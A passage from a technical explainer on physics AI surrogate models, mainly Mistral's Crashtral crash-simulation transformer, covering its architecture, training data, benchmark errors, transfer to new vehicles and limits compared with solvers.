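| Cars (DrivAerML) | AB-UPT | 8.8 million | 400 |
| Wings | AB-UPT | 7.1 million | 25,727 |
| Hopper | NeuralDEM, without time steps | 50 million | 800 |
| Fluidised bed | NeuralDEM, with time steps | 850 million | 360 |
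| Fusion plasma | GyroSwin | up to 1 billion | 241 |

The training method is largely the same throughout. A solver computes the fields, and a transformer is trained to reproduce them. Some components also recur, such as supernodes, which AB-UPT uses to represent the shape of a car and NeuralDEM uses to represent the grains in a fluidised bed. Mistral's claim is therefore right if "model class" means transformers trained on solver output, but unproven if it means AB-UPT, because the AB-UPT results on Mistral's list all concern air flowing around a solid body.

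The trained weights are much less portable. Emmi trained the hopper and fluidised-bed models separately, each on its own data, according to Emmi AI's *NeuralDEM*, the page for the released weights. Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether weights transfer between cars and wings. The table gives their relative L2 errors, averaged over four quantities:

| Training data | Error on DrivAerNet++ cars | Error on Emmi's wings |
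|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ cars | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Emmi's wings | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Six collections of cars and aircraft | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A model trained only on cars is nearly useless for wings, and vice versa. One network can handle both, with a small loss of accuracy, but only if it is trained on both.

Fine-tuning works better than this suggests. Zhou and colleagues tested the network trained on six collections on submarines, which it had not seen before. Its error was 0.52 without further training, 0.14 after training on two submarine simulations and 0.09 after eight. A network that started from random parameters had an error of 0.33 after eight. Across four new collections, the pre-trained network needed four to eight simulations to match a new one trained on 64. The main tests used a related network called SMART, but AB-UPT showed the same pattern.

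This could save a customer a lot of money, but the benefit varies. For an airliner in a landing or take-off configuration, the error was still 0.33 after eight simulations. All ten collections also contain steady flows of air or water around a body. There is little reason to expect weights from car aerodynamics to help with grains or plasma, where the equations and the predicted quantities differ.

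### Applications without published results

The launch post mentions chip packages, lithography optics, electric motors, batteries and underground reservoirs, but none of the seven papers on Mistral's list covers any of them. Some of these may be easier than the problems above. Heat spreads smoothly through a chip package, for example, even though the material changes abruptly from layer to layer.

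Lithography optics, the business of Mistral's partner ASML, is probably harder. The electric field of the light changes sign over less than 100 nanometres, and a small shift in the wave can turn a bright spot into a dark one. For underground reservoirs, the input is uncertain because engineers know the rock mainly from a few wells and indirect measurements. They would have to run a surrogate on many possible versions of the reservoir. The surrogate's speed would help, but its accuracy would depend on whether the training simulations covered similar rock.

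## How does Crashtral predict how a car deforms?

Crashtral takes an engineer's finite element model of a car and predicts where every point of the structure will be at a chosen moment of a frontal crash. It also predicts the stress in the metal and how far the metal has permanently stretched. Its network, Armadillo, is a transformer like AB-UPT, but its design follows the way crash engineers describe a car, as parts made of small elements and joined by welds and bolts.

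### Why a crash is harder to learn than airflow

The car aerodynamics models predict a flow averaged over time. A crash has no such average. It lasts about a tenth of a second, and its outcome depends on the order in which things happen. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CarCrashNet*, a public collection of crash simulations, write the equation that the solver works through as follows (slightly simplified here):

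M ü + f_int(u, u̇) + f_cont(u, u̇) = f_ext

This is Newton's second law for the whole car. The vector u contains the displacement of every node (a corner point of an element), u̇ and ü are the velocities and accelerations, and M contains the masses. f_int is the force with which the deformed metal resists, f_cont is the force between parts that touch, and f_ext is any external load.

The contact force between two parts is zero until they meet and then rises steeply. At the impact speed in Crashtral's simulations, a gap of 10 mm closes in 0.6 milliseconds. If a design change moves a bracket by a few millimetres, the bracket may slide past the engine instead of hitting it, and everything behind it deforms differently. Neural networks tend to smooth out such sudden changes, as they do with shocks on a wing.

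Buckling is also sudden. A thin-walled steel beam pressed lengthways stays straight up to a certain load and then folds. For a flat plate of thickness t and width b, the stress at which it buckles is proportional to (t/b)², so a sheet 10% thicker withstands 21% more stress. That difference can decide which section of a front rail folds first, and the first fold changes the load on all the other sections.

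How steel responds to a load also depends on how it has already been deformed. Below its yield strength it springs back, but beyond that it stays bent and becomes harder. Two pieces with the same shape can therefore be under different stress if they reached that shape in different ways.

A car body also consists of hundreds of pressed sheets joined by several thousand spot welds. Two sheets lying against each other look the same with or without a weld, but behave quite differently in a crash. Car engineers outside Mistral give similar reasons for the difficulty. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model–Orchestrated Workflow*, by Ito, Katagiri and Shiraishi, contrasts crashes with aerodynamics and names contact, material behaviour and abrupt changes of state as the obstacles for surrogates.

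### What one simulation costs

A crash solver moves forward in very small steps. In each one it works out the forces, gets the accelerations from them, and updates the velocities and positions. The step must be shorter than the time a pressure wave needs to cross the smallest element:

Δt ≤ L/c

For steel elements L = 5 mm wide, with a wave speed c of about 5,000 m/s, the time step can be at most about one microsecond. Simulating a 0.12-second crash then takes about 120,000 steps. Halving the element width quadruples the number of elements in a metal sheet and doubles the number of steps, so the simulation needs eight times as much computation.

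Mistral said a full-vehicle run took hours on hundreds or thousands of cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. The trade magazine DEVELOP3D gives 10 to 12 hours for a single frontal crash at 56 km/h in *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*, an article about a competing product.

The computing is fairly cheap. At the cloud price used earlier for the airflow simulations (3 dollars an hour for 96 cores), 24 hours on 1,000 cores would cost 750 dollars, excluding the licence for a commercial solver. According to Elrefaie and colleagues, Toyota estimated in 2010 that a physical crash test cost about 30,000 dollars and took 11 working days. The wait is probably the bigger problem for engineers, since each round of design changes can take a day.

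Brandstetter, now Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering, told Dotson that car makers spend roughly 30% of the time between the first design and production on crash simulations, and that development could shrink from three years to two. But 30% of three years is just under 11 months, so even if crash simulation took no time, car makers would save slightly less than a year.

### Fifty-five thousand crashes at one speed

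According to Mistral's technical report, as summarised in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026), the researchers collected 55,049 full-vehicle simulations of ten vehicles and pre-trained Crashtral on 39,824 of them, covering eight vehicles. The finite element models of these vehicles are public and come from the US road safety agency NHTSA and the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis (CCSA), a research centre.

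Generating the data took about 12 million core-hours. That is 218 core-hours per simulation, or a little over two hours on 100 cores. At the same cloud price as before, one simulation costs about 7 dollars and the whole collection about 375,000 dollars. The 500 DrivAerML airflow simulations needed about two and a half times as much computing.

The crash simulations need so little computing because their meshes are coarse. The pre-training meshes have 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, while Mistral says that meshes for production vehicles have over 20 million. A mesh with ten times as many nodes has elements about 3.2 times narrower, so it needs about 32 times as much computing. That would be about 7,000 core-hours, or seven hours on 1,000 cores, which agrees with Mistral's account of industrial runs. So Crashtral learned mostly from simplified versions of the simulations it is meant to approximate.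 Coarse elements cannot reproduce tight folds in the metal and often make a structure seem stiffer than it is.

Mistral's researchers used OpenRadioss, an open-source solver that Elrefaie and colleagues had checked on public vehicle models. Its peak force on the wall differed by 7.2% from that of LS-DYNA, the commercial solver many car makers use, and its peak energy absorbed differed by 0.5%. Compared with physical tests, the peak force was about 15% too high and the impact about 20% too short. Mistral's settings may differ, but errors of this size would end up in the training data.

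Every simulation in Crashtral's training data is a full-width impact on a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), the speed of a standard NHTSA test. Crashtral accepts impact speed as an input, but it cannot have learned the effect of changing the speed from this data. At 64 km/h, a car has 29% more energy to absorb, enough to crush parts that stay intact at 56.3 km/h. Elrefaie and colleagues varied the speed in their own data from 50 to 64 km/h.

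### From a million elements to 10,000 tokens

Crashtral takes as input the finite element mesh of the undamaged vehicle, including its parts and connectors, along with the impact speed and the moment for which the user wants a prediction. Most elements in the mesh are shells, flat pieces that represent thin sheet metal.

Attention among a million elements would require a trillion pairs in every layer. Where AB-UPT draws a random sample of points, Armadillo groups neighbouring elements, in these steps:

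1. It divides each part into patches of at most 128 elements and turns each patch into one token. A mesh of a million elements becomes about 10,000 tokens, and the number of pairs falls to 100 million.
2. It adds a token for each part, such as a door panel or a rail.
3. It adds a token for each connector, which may be a spot weld, a bolt, a joint or a strip of adhesive.
4. Patch tokens exchange information with one another across the whole vehicle through self-attention, and part tokens do the same at their own level.
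5. Connector tokens and patch tokens exchange information through cross-attention, so that a weld can link the sheets on either side of it.

Mistral writes of "several thousand tokens" in its own post, which is about right for the smaller meshes.

The patches follow geodesics, the shortest paths along the metal. AB-UPT's supernodes gather all points within a certain straight-line distance, which works for the outside of a car. In a crash structure, this would group parts that can deform differently. For example, the two walls of a hollow rail may be only 5 cm apart, yet one can fold inwards while the other folds outwards. The distance between them is longer along the surface, so a patch that follows the metal is less likely to contain pieces of both.

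The connector tokens let the network distinguish sheets that are welded together from sheets that only touch, which it can't do from the shape alone. Part tokens give it a shorter route between distant regions, such as the bumper and the cabin floor.

If patches stay at 128 elements, a mesh of 20 million elements gives about 200,000 tokens and 400 times as many token pairs as a mesh of one million. Grouping elements into patches reduces the number of pairs, but that number still grows quadratically with mesh size. AB-UPT avoids this growth by keeping the number of anchors fixed, but a crash model can hardly leave out most of the structure, because a fold may start anywhere.

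### How the decoder turns tokens into bent metal

The decoder works from coarse to fine. In simplified form, it predicts the displacement of a node as a sum:

u = u_part + u_patch + u_node

The contribution of the part is a rigid motion, which shifts and turns the part without changing its shape:

u_part(X) = (R − I)(X − c) + s

Here X is the node's position before the crash, c is the centre of the part, R is a rotation, I is the identity matrix and s is a shift. The patch contributes a rigid correction of the same kind, plus quadratic terms such as ax² + bxy + cy², which bend or twist the patch. The last term is a separate small correction for each node.

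Suppose a node on a door moves 603 mm forward before the car stops. The part might account for 590 mm of this, the patch for 12 mm and the node's own correction for 1 mm. If the network predicted each node's full movement directly, with independent errors of 1%, neighbouring nodes would be wrong by about 6 mm in different directions. With nodes 5 mm apart, the elements between them would look torn or turned inside out. When the three contributions are added instead, neighbouring nodes share those of the part and patch, so an error in either moves the whole door or patch slightly to the wrong place but leaves the local shape of the metal intact.

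A different part of the decoder predicts two quantities for each deformable shell element. One is the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in different directions into a single number. For a thin sheet with stresses σ_x and σ_y along two perpendicular directions and a shear stress τ, it is

σ_v = √(σ_x² − σ_x σ_y + σ_y² + 3τ²)

With values of 300, 100 and 50 megapascals, the von Mises stress is 278 megapascals. Steel with a yield strength of 350 megapascals would spring back from this, while steel with a yield strength of 250 megapascals would already have deformed permanently. The other quantity is plastic strain, which measures that permanent deformation. Engineers look for areas where it nears the limit at which the metal tears.

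### Why one pass can give any moment

A solver has to compute 100,000 steps to simulate a tenth of a second. Crashtral takes the time as an input, much as NeuralDEM does for its hopper, and predicts the state at that time directly from the undamaged car. The training simulations contain the car's state at many moments, so the network can learn displacement as a function of position and time. Direct prediction is possible because the vehicle and the impact conditions determine the whole course of the simulated crash.

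Errors therefore don't build up from step to step. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a Transolver network that does predict crashes step by step. The displacements it predicted at the driver's and passenger's feet stayed close to the solver's throughout the crash, but only after the network was trained over many steps in a row. The accelerations it predicted were much less accurate, probably because the training compared only displacements.

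That weakness could affect a one-pass model too, since acceleration depends on how quickly the displacement changes. Suppose the predicted position wobbles around the correct one by A = 1 mm, with a period T of 10 milliseconds. The resulting error in the acceleration reaches

A(2π/T)² = 0.001 × (628)² ≈ 395 m/s²

or about 40 times the acceleration of gravity (40 g). An error that nobody would notice in a picture of the wreck can make the deceleration useless, and the deceleration largely determines how badly the occupants are hurt.

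A network that predicts each moment separately could predict slightly less plastic strain at 65 milliseconds than at 60, unless its design rules this out. That would be physically wrong, because bent metal doesn't straighten itself, so plastic strain can only grow during a crash. A solver avoids this error because it computes each step from the previous one.

The time between the saved states also limits how much detail the model can learn. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Crashtral tracks stress every five milliseconds. A car at 56.3 km/h covers 78 mm in that time. If the training data have the same spacing, predictions between those times are interpolated and could miss a brief peak in stress.

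### Comparison with other architectures

Mistral's researchers trained Armadillo at three sizes, with 29 million, 358 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Even the smallest has more than three times as many parameters as the AB-UPT version for DrivAerML. To compare Armadillo with other designs, they trained and tested all of them on a single pickup truck. The test set contained 873 crashes (Schock, 2026, *Mistral Crashtral*).

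| Size | Armadillo's displacement error | SMART's displacement error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm | 15% |
| Medium | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm | 17% |
| Large | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm | 16% |

Razzaq reports that Armadillo had the lowest error of the eight architectures and needed less computing to train. SMART was the best of the others, and is probably the same network that Zhou and colleagues tested on cars, aircraft and submarines. The rest include Transolver, GeoTransolver and a MeshGraphNet-Transformer. GeoTransolver adds information about the surrounding shape to every layer of Transolver. *BAT-NO* (2026) explains that the MeshGraphNet-Transformer passes messages between neighbouring mesh nodes and uses attention for longer distances.

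The small Armadillo beats the large SMART, so the design matters more here than the number of parameters. Making Armadillo 52 times larger lowers its error by only 9%. However, Mistral's researchers trained the competing models themselves. In *CarBench*, AB-UPT's error was 13% higher when an outside group trained it, so Armadillo's lead of about 16% could partly come from the researchers knowing their own network better. The lead is nearly the same at all three sizes, which makes this less likely.

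The benefit of the design is clearer in the bending errors, which were 0.71 degrees for Armadillo, 0.92 for a network called CrashSolver and 2.83 for SMART. SMART gets the position of the metal nearly right, but its bending error is four times Armadillo's. CrashSolver, which Elrefaie and colleagues introduced with their dataset, also uses the vehicle's parts. It sorts them into groups such as bumper, rails and cabin floor, processes each group separately and then exchanges information between the groups. The two networks built around parts have much smaller bending errors than SMART, which suggests that the part structure reduces these errors.

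Elrefaie and colleagues' own tests also support this. On a Toyota Yaris, with about 400 training simulations, CrashSolver and Transolver had similar root-mean-square errors of 21.8 and 22.6 mm. On a Chevrolet Silverado pickup, with only 56 training simulations, the errors were 61.5 and 84.0 mm. Knowledge of the parts seems to matter more when the vehicle is complex or the data are scarce, although the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

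Mistral's phrase "millimetre-scale accuracy" fairly describes the averages in the table, but averages can hide large local errors. If 10% of the nodes were wrong by 50 mm and the rest by 3 mm, the average error would be 7.7 mm. In a frontal crash, much of the vehicle behind the front seats barely deforms, so only a minority of the nodes are hard to predict.

Safety engineers also need the deceleration. Schock gives these average errors for the pickup crashes:

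| Quantity | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration | 5.65% | 7.37% |
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |

The occupant load criterion (OLC) is the deceleration of an idealised occupant who moves freely for 65 mm relative to the car, until the belt tightens, and then slows at a constant rate over the next 235 mm. If a car came to rest from 56.3 km/h at a steady 20 g, its front would crush by 62 cm and the OLC would be about 24 g. An error of 0.7% would then be less than 0.2 g.

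The change in speed is easy to predict because every vehicle hits the wall at the same speed and ends up nearly at rest. Predicting the average for every vehicle might be almost as accurate. Peak deceleration is harder to predict because it depends on a few milliseconds of the crash, and its error is eight times that of the OLC. An error of 5.65% is 2.3 g for a peak of 40 g. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much peak deceleration differs between the designs an engineer wants to compare.

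### Run time and memory

According to Razzaq, Crashtral takes 9 seconds to predict one moment of a crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes, using one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. "Seconds" is therefore accurate for a single moment. Predicting 30 moments, enough to cover 150 milliseconds at five-millisecond intervals, would take four and a half minutes on the same GPU if each takes equally long. That is 320 times faster than a 24-hour simulation, which also uses hundreds or thousands of processor cores.

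Training needs more memory than inference because the program has to keep intermediate results to adjust the parameters. One H200 can train the medium model on a mesh of 30 million nodes. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the researchers can split a single vehicle across several GPUs, so four H200s can handle 60 million nodes. A car maker could therefore adapt the medium model to its own vehicles on a single server.

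Unlike AB-UPT, which can start from a CAD surface, Crashtral needs a finished finite element model, with its mesh, parts and connectors. An engineer who moves a rail or adds a weld has to update that model before running a prediction. Changing the thickness of a sheet takes moments because the mesh stays the same, but a new body shape can require days of meshing and assembly.

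## Does what Crashtral learns on some vehicles carry over to others?

What Crashtral learns on some vehicles carries over only partly to others. On a pickup outside its training data, its predictions are off by about 10 cm on average. It needs dozens of solver simulations of that pickup before it becomes useful, although other models need more.

Mistral tested whether one pre-trained model can handle many vehicles and both coarse and fine simulations, and whether this ability improves with scale, as it does in language models. The company says its results, which cover only crashes, support both hypotheses. Brandstetter cautioned in Dotson's report that using the same model in many fields of engineering may be difficult.

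### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error falls as the model or its training set grows. It often has the form

E(N) = E∞ + a N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters or training simulations, E∞ is the error that remains however large N becomes, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks. If E∞ is small, the measurements lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers can then train a few small models, extend the line and estimate how good a much more expensive one would be.

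The errors on a single pickup in the previous section (7.80, 7.33 and 7.11 mm for 29 million, 358 million and 1.5 billion parameters) allow a rough estimate. Ignoring E∞,

α = ln(7.80/7.11) / ln(1,500/29) ≈ 0.023

With this exponent, doubling the number of parameters lowers the error by 1.6%, and lowering it a further 10% would take a model about 90 times as large. The exponent is 0.025 between the small and medium models and 0.021 between the medium and large ones. The curve may be flattening, but three model sizes are too few to tell.

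This trend is weak, but it may not matter for Mistral's argument. Variants of one pickup have a lot in common, so a small network can learn most of what there is to learn from them, while eight vehicles give a large network more to learn. Mistral says the model trained on all eight keeps improving with more data and parameters, and that the 1.5-billion-parameter version is the most accurate. This supports the claim that scale helps, but doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves with scale.

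The 40,000 training simulations cover only eight vehicles, with about 5,000 variants of each. Another 5,000 variants of a pickup would probably improve predictions for that pickup much more than for an unfamiliar van. So even a precise scaling law for the number of simulations would not show how many different vehicles the model needs to predict crashes for unfamiliar ones. Vehicles are also harder to add than simulations, because few full-vehicle models are public and car makers keep theirs secret.

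### One generalist against eight specialists

Mistral's researchers compared a generalist model, trained on all eight vehicles, with eight specialists, each trained on one. They gave both sides the same amount of computing. The generalist with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower error than the specialists, according to *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* (O'Shei, 2026).

If the eight specialists were the same size as the generalist and together used the same amount of computing, each had an eighth of that computing and about 5,000 simulations. The generalist and the specialists then trained on each simulation equally often. The generalist therefore had no extra training on any one vehicle, and its lower error would have to come from training on the other seven.

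Razzaq writes that this result depends on scale, and the reported win is for the largest model, so smaller generalists probably did less well against their specialists. If the eight vehicles had nothing in common, a generalist with 29 million parameters would have fewer than 4 million for each, while a specialist could use all 29 million for one. A generalist with 1.5 billion parameters would still have almost 190 million per vehicle.

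In the aerodynamic tests, combining data had mixed results. AB-UPT did better when trained on two SUV body types together, but not when trained on two airspeeds together. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained on both cars and aircraft did slightly worse. Crashtral's eight vehicles all hit the same wall at the same speed, which probably makes it easier for what the network learns on one vehicle to carry over to the others.

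A car maker could therefore use one model for its whole range instead of maintaining one per vehicle. DEVELOP3D reports that Luminary trained its competing crash model on 5,000 simulations of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, which makes it a specialist. But the generalist's better results on its eight training vehicles do not show that it would work on a vehicle outside that set.

### An unfamiliar pickup

On a pickup it was not trained on (zero-shot), Crashtral has an error of 106.2 mm, according to Razzaq. After fine-tuning on 100 simulations of that pickup, the error falls to 16.9 mm.

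An average error of 106 mm could come largely from misjudging how far the front of the vehicle crushes, because everything behind the crushed part then ends up in the wrong place too. A vehicle that stops from 56.3 km/h at a steady 20 g crushes by 62 cm, and one that stops at 24 g crushes by 52 cm. Mistaking one for the other would put most of the body 10 cm out of place by the end of the crash. A few simulations would probably be enough to correct such an error in overall stiffness, which would fit the large improvement after fine-tuning. But the same average could also come from predicting folds in the wrong places, which is harder to correct.

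In either case, engineers can't rely on the zero-shot prediction, because a slightly thicker rail may change the crush by only a centimetre or two. The model could still rank designs correctly if its error were the same for every variant, but there is little reason to expect that from a model this far off.

So Crashtral is a "foundation" model only as a starting point for further training, whereas large language models got that name partly because they can do many tasks without it. Mistral writes that Crashtral "generalizes crash physics across vehicles". This fairly describes its results on the eight training vehicles and how quickly it adapts to others, but it is misleading if it suggests that an engineer can load a new car and get a usable answer without further training.

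A single pickup is also weak evidence about unfamiliar vehicles in general. In *CarBench*, Transolver predicted airflow on notchbacks well without having been trained on any, but failed on fastbacks. Crashtral may likewise do better on a small car that resembles one in its training set, or worse on a van that resembles none.

Even 16.9 mm is more than twice the 7.11 mm that the largest Armadillo network achieved when Mistral's researchers trained it on one pickup. But that network probably trained on far more than 100 simulations, and the two pickups may not be equally hard to predict.

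The need for new simulations is a drawback because Mistral promotes Crashtral for early development, when a car maker has few simulations of the new design. An update of an existing car is an easier case because the archive already contains simulations of a similar car.

### How many simulations does fine-tuning save?

Schock reports that Crashtral needed 44 simulations to reach a target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck, compared with 108 for the best single-vehicle model. That model had probably been pre-trained on another vehicle and then fine-tuned on the truck, because "best" implies a choice among several. If so, training on eight vehicles rather than one cut the number of new simulations by 59%. The saving over a model trained from scratch would be larger.

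"Truck" often means a pickup in American English, so this may be the same vehicle as in the zero-shot test. If so, the target must be looser than 16.9 mm, since Crashtral reached it with 44 simulations and error normally falls with more simulations. That would make the figure of 44 less impressive, because car makers may need greater accuracy and therefore more simulations.

Pre-training saved more simulations when Crashtral had to adapt to a finer mesh. Faisal reports that it reached a relative error of about 3% on meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training, with 18 times fewer simulations than a model trained from scratch. "Ten times finer" most likely means ten times as many nodes, or roughly 7 to 27 million, which fits Faisal's description of the meshes as close to industrial fidelity.

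This may be the most valuable result for a car maker, because most of the training can use coarse-mesh simulations, and each fine-mesh simulation needs about 32 times as much computing. In a made-up example, a model trained from scratch needs 180 fine-mesh simulations and Crashtral needs 10. At 7,000 core-hours each, the simulations take 1.26 million core-hours for the model trained from scratch and 70,000 for Crashtral.

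The ratio of 18 is not comparable to the 44 and 108 simulations for the truck, because it comes from a different task and is measured against a weaker competitor, a model with no pre-training. The accuracy is also hard to interpret. O'Shei describes it as "millimeter-scale accuracy for plastic strain and displacement", but plastic strain has no unit of length. If the 3% refers to displacement and a typical point moves 600 mm, the error is 18 mm, which is closer to centimetre scale.

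### From crushed metal to the load on an occupant

Engineers also need to know what a crash does to the people inside the car. The occupant load criterion (OLC) estimates this from the car's motion alone.

For a car that stops from 56.3 km/h (15.6 m/s) at a steady 20 g, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The front crushes by 0.62 m, and the occupant can move another 0.30 m inside the car (65 mm before the belt tightens and 235 mm after). This gives the occupant 0.92 m in which to stop.
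2. The car takes √(2 × 0.065/196) = 0.026 seconds to fall 65 mm behind the occupant. In that time the occupant covers 15.6 × 0.026 = 0.40 m at full speed.
3. That leaves 0.52 m for braking, so the OLC is 15.6²/(2 × 0.52) = 234 m/s², or about 24 g.

The occupant slows more abruptly than the car because the first 0.40 m does not slow the occupant. If the front crushes by only 0.52 m, the same calculation gives about 28 g.

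Razzaq reports that Crashtral's OLC predictions on 128 held-out crashes were off by 0.56 g on average, with an R² of 0.96. An error of that size is 2.3% of a 24 g OLC, about three times the large model's 0.70% error on 873 crashes of a single pickup.

The two figures also show roughly how much the OLC varied among the 128 crashes. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.56 g corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.70 g. An R² of 0.96 means that this is √0.04, or a fifth, of the standard deviation of the solver's values, which must then be about 3.5 g. A spread this wide suggests that the test included several vehicles. Part of the high R² may come from the easier task of telling a stiff vehicle from a soft one, much as the wing's changing angle raised the R² for the airliner.

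With independent errors of 0.70 g, the model would have a 98% chance of correctly ranking two designs whose OLC differs by 2 g, and a 69% chance if they differ by 0.5 g. The chance may be higher for two variants of the same car, because the model's errors on them probably go in the same direction and partly cancel.

### Why the position can be right and the deceleration wrong

The OLC depends mostly on distances, such as how far the car has moved when the belt tightens and how far it crushes in total. A model that predicts displacement well will therefore usually predict the OLC well too, but not necessarily peak deceleration.

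Researchers from Nvidia and General Motors encountered this problem in their 2025 paper, *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*. They trained networks on 150 simulations of a body-in-white, the welded shell of a car before the factory adds doors, engine and seats. The simulations varied the thickness of 38 of the shell's more than 200 parts. The researchers tested predicting any moment directly, as Crashtral does, and two ways of stepping through the crash. The networks reproduced the overall deformation reasonably well but the accelerations poorly.

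Displacement is acceleration integrated twice over time, so brief acceleration errors in opposite directions largely cancel, as in the earlier example of a 1 mm wobble. A training objective that compares only positions therefore hardly penalises these errors.

Adding acceleration to the training objective might help, but the solver's accelerations contain rapid vibrations that engineers filter out before reading off a peak, so the network would need to train on filtered values. Crashtral was also much less accurate on peak deceleration than on the OLC, so an accurate OLC is not evidence that the whole deceleration curve is right.

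The body-in-white study was a first step on a much smaller problem than Crashtral's. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that it covered only one design of a simplified structure, rather than a whole vehicle, and that its data are not public.

### CarCrashNet as a comparison

Elrefaie and colleagues published CarCrashNet in May 2026 to address these gaps. It contains 825 full-vehicle simulations of a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado. Crashtral's collection is 67 times as large and covers ten vehicles, but all at the same impact speed. Speed varies in CarCrashNet, where the fastest crashes have 64% more energy than the slowest.

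The designs vary less. Each simulation is defined by the speed and two scale factors, which make groups of sheets in the front structure and the lower rails up to 10% thicker or thinner. The shape of the vehicle stays the same. CarCrashNet also includes 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole that vary the steel strength, the pole's diameter and the point of impact.

Its comparison with physical tests matters for Crashtral too, because Mistral used the same solver, OpenRadioss. The simulated impact was about 20% shorter than the physical one, but its duration differed by only 2.6% from the result in the commercial solver LS-DYNA, so LS-DYNA must also have been far from the physical test. The likely cause is something both simulations shared, such as the public vehicle model with its simplified parts and material data. If so, generating Crashtral's training data with a commercial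 solver would not have made the data much more realistic. Using a car maker's own vehicle models might have, because its engineers have adjusted them to match physical tests.

For a given mass, force is proportional to deceleration, so the 15% excess in peak force would turn a true peak of 40 g into 46 g in the simulation. That 6 g error is larger than the 2.3 g that Crashtral typically adds at such a peak. For a vehicle Crashtral was trained on, the training simulations may therefore be a bigger source of error than the network.

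Mistral plans to release Crashtral's weights in January 2027. Outside researchers could then test the model on CarCrashNet, which would show how it performs at other speeds. The test might reveal little about how it performs on unfamiliar vehicles, however, because Mistral's ten vehicles also come from public collections and may include some of the three in CarCrashNet.

### Other crashes, torn metal and occupants

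Crashtral's published results are all for a full-width impact on a rigid wall at a single speed. In many real crashes and several standard tests, only part of the front hits the obstacle. One rail then absorbs most of the energy, the car rotates, and a wheel may push into the footwell. The training data include neither these partial impacts nor barriers that deform, which spread the load differently from a rigid wall. Faisal reports that Mistral plans to add side and rear impacts in future versions.

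A network can learn to predict side impacts if it has suitable data. In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026), Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues at the car maker SEAT and the testing company IDIADA trained several networks on simulations of a car sliding sideways into a pole. The best had a root-mean-square error of 3.20 mm on 25 test crashes. This result isn't directly comparable with Crashtral's, because the type of crash is different and the test covered only variants of one vehicle.

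Curtosi and colleagues also checked the survival space, the distance between the pillar behind the front door and the tunnel in the middle of the floor. The direction of the error matters here because a model that predicts too little space may lead engineers to reinforce a car unnecessarily, while one that predicts too much may lead them to approve a dangerous design. Some networks with competitive average errors also produced irregular dents that made the deformed structure hard to interpret. Crashtral's average errors could hide both the direction of its errors and dents like these.

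Material failure is another gap. None of the outputs Razzaq lists shows where a sheet has torn, so engineers must infer tears from the plastic strain. A torn sheet or broken weld no longer carries any load, so the surrounding metal suddenly has to carry more. CarCrashNet records which elements have failed, so a network trained on it could learn to predict failure directly. O'Shei considers new composite materials and unusual crumple zones the real test for Crashtral. Composites are a particular concern because carbon fibre tends to splinter where steel would fold.

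Crashtral does not predict the motion of occupants either. The OLC is calculated for a simplified occupant with a perfect belt and no airbag, head or legs. Two cars can have the same OLC even if the footwell stays intact in one and collapses on the driver's feet in the other. To estimate injuries, engineers still have to simulate a dummy with its belt and airbag. That simulation can use the car's motion as input, but errors in the predicted deceleration would then affect the results for the dummy.

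## Can these models replace a solver?

In its launch post, Mistral calls physics AI "not a replacement for first-principles solvers in every regime". It expects the models to handle the vast majority of runs in the design loop and keeps solvers for verification and edge cases. Likewise, in the workflow described in the Crashtral post, engineers explore designs with the model, then run detailed simulations and physical tests on the most promising ones. Mistral calls physical crash tests "the final reference".

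Publicity for such models often goes further. Faisal wrote in a headline that Crashtral simulates car crashes in seconds. PhysicsX, a competitor, says in its post *The Real Promise of Physics AI Isn't Faster Simulation* that the dominant story about physics AI has been about replacing numerical solvers. SimScale says physics AI doesn't replace solvers, though the company sells both and has a solver business to protect.

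Even Mistral's "vast majority" is a strong claim. Whether it holds for a particular manufacturer depends on how good its simulations are, how much its new designs differ from its old ones, and how much a solver run costs it today.

### Errors copied from the solver

As its training set grows, a surrogate trained on simulations gets closer to the solver, which may itself be wrong. Ashton and colleagues express this as a scaling law, slightly simplified here:

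E ≈ ε + c/N^β

E is the surrogate's error compared with the real flow, ε is the solver's own error, N is the number of training simulations and c is a constant. The assumed value of β, about 0.43, comes from an earlier model for simpler equations. At that value, ten times as many simulations shrink the second term by a factor of 2.7, provided the network grows too, but no amount of data reduces ε.

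An engineer who runs the solver accepts the same ε, so this is an objection to surrogates only if the alternative is a better solver or a physical test. A surrogate can even be more accurate than the solver it replaces, because it can learn from a better solver that takes too much compute to run on every design. For illustration, Ashton and colleagues assume an error of 5% for RANS and 3% for LES. If a surrogate trained on LES adds an independent error of 3%, the total is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%, less than the 5% for RANS. If the two errors always went in the same direction, the total would be 6%, and RANS would be more accurate.

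Training on measurements instead would avoid the solver's error, but measurements are too sparse. Sensors cover a limited number of points, mostly on the surface or in a few planes, and some areas, such as the underside of a car, are hard to measure. The wind also changes from one road test to the next, and the walls and mounting in a wind tunnel affect the flow. Measurements can help correct a surrogate, but they can't supply the millions of values per car that it learns from.

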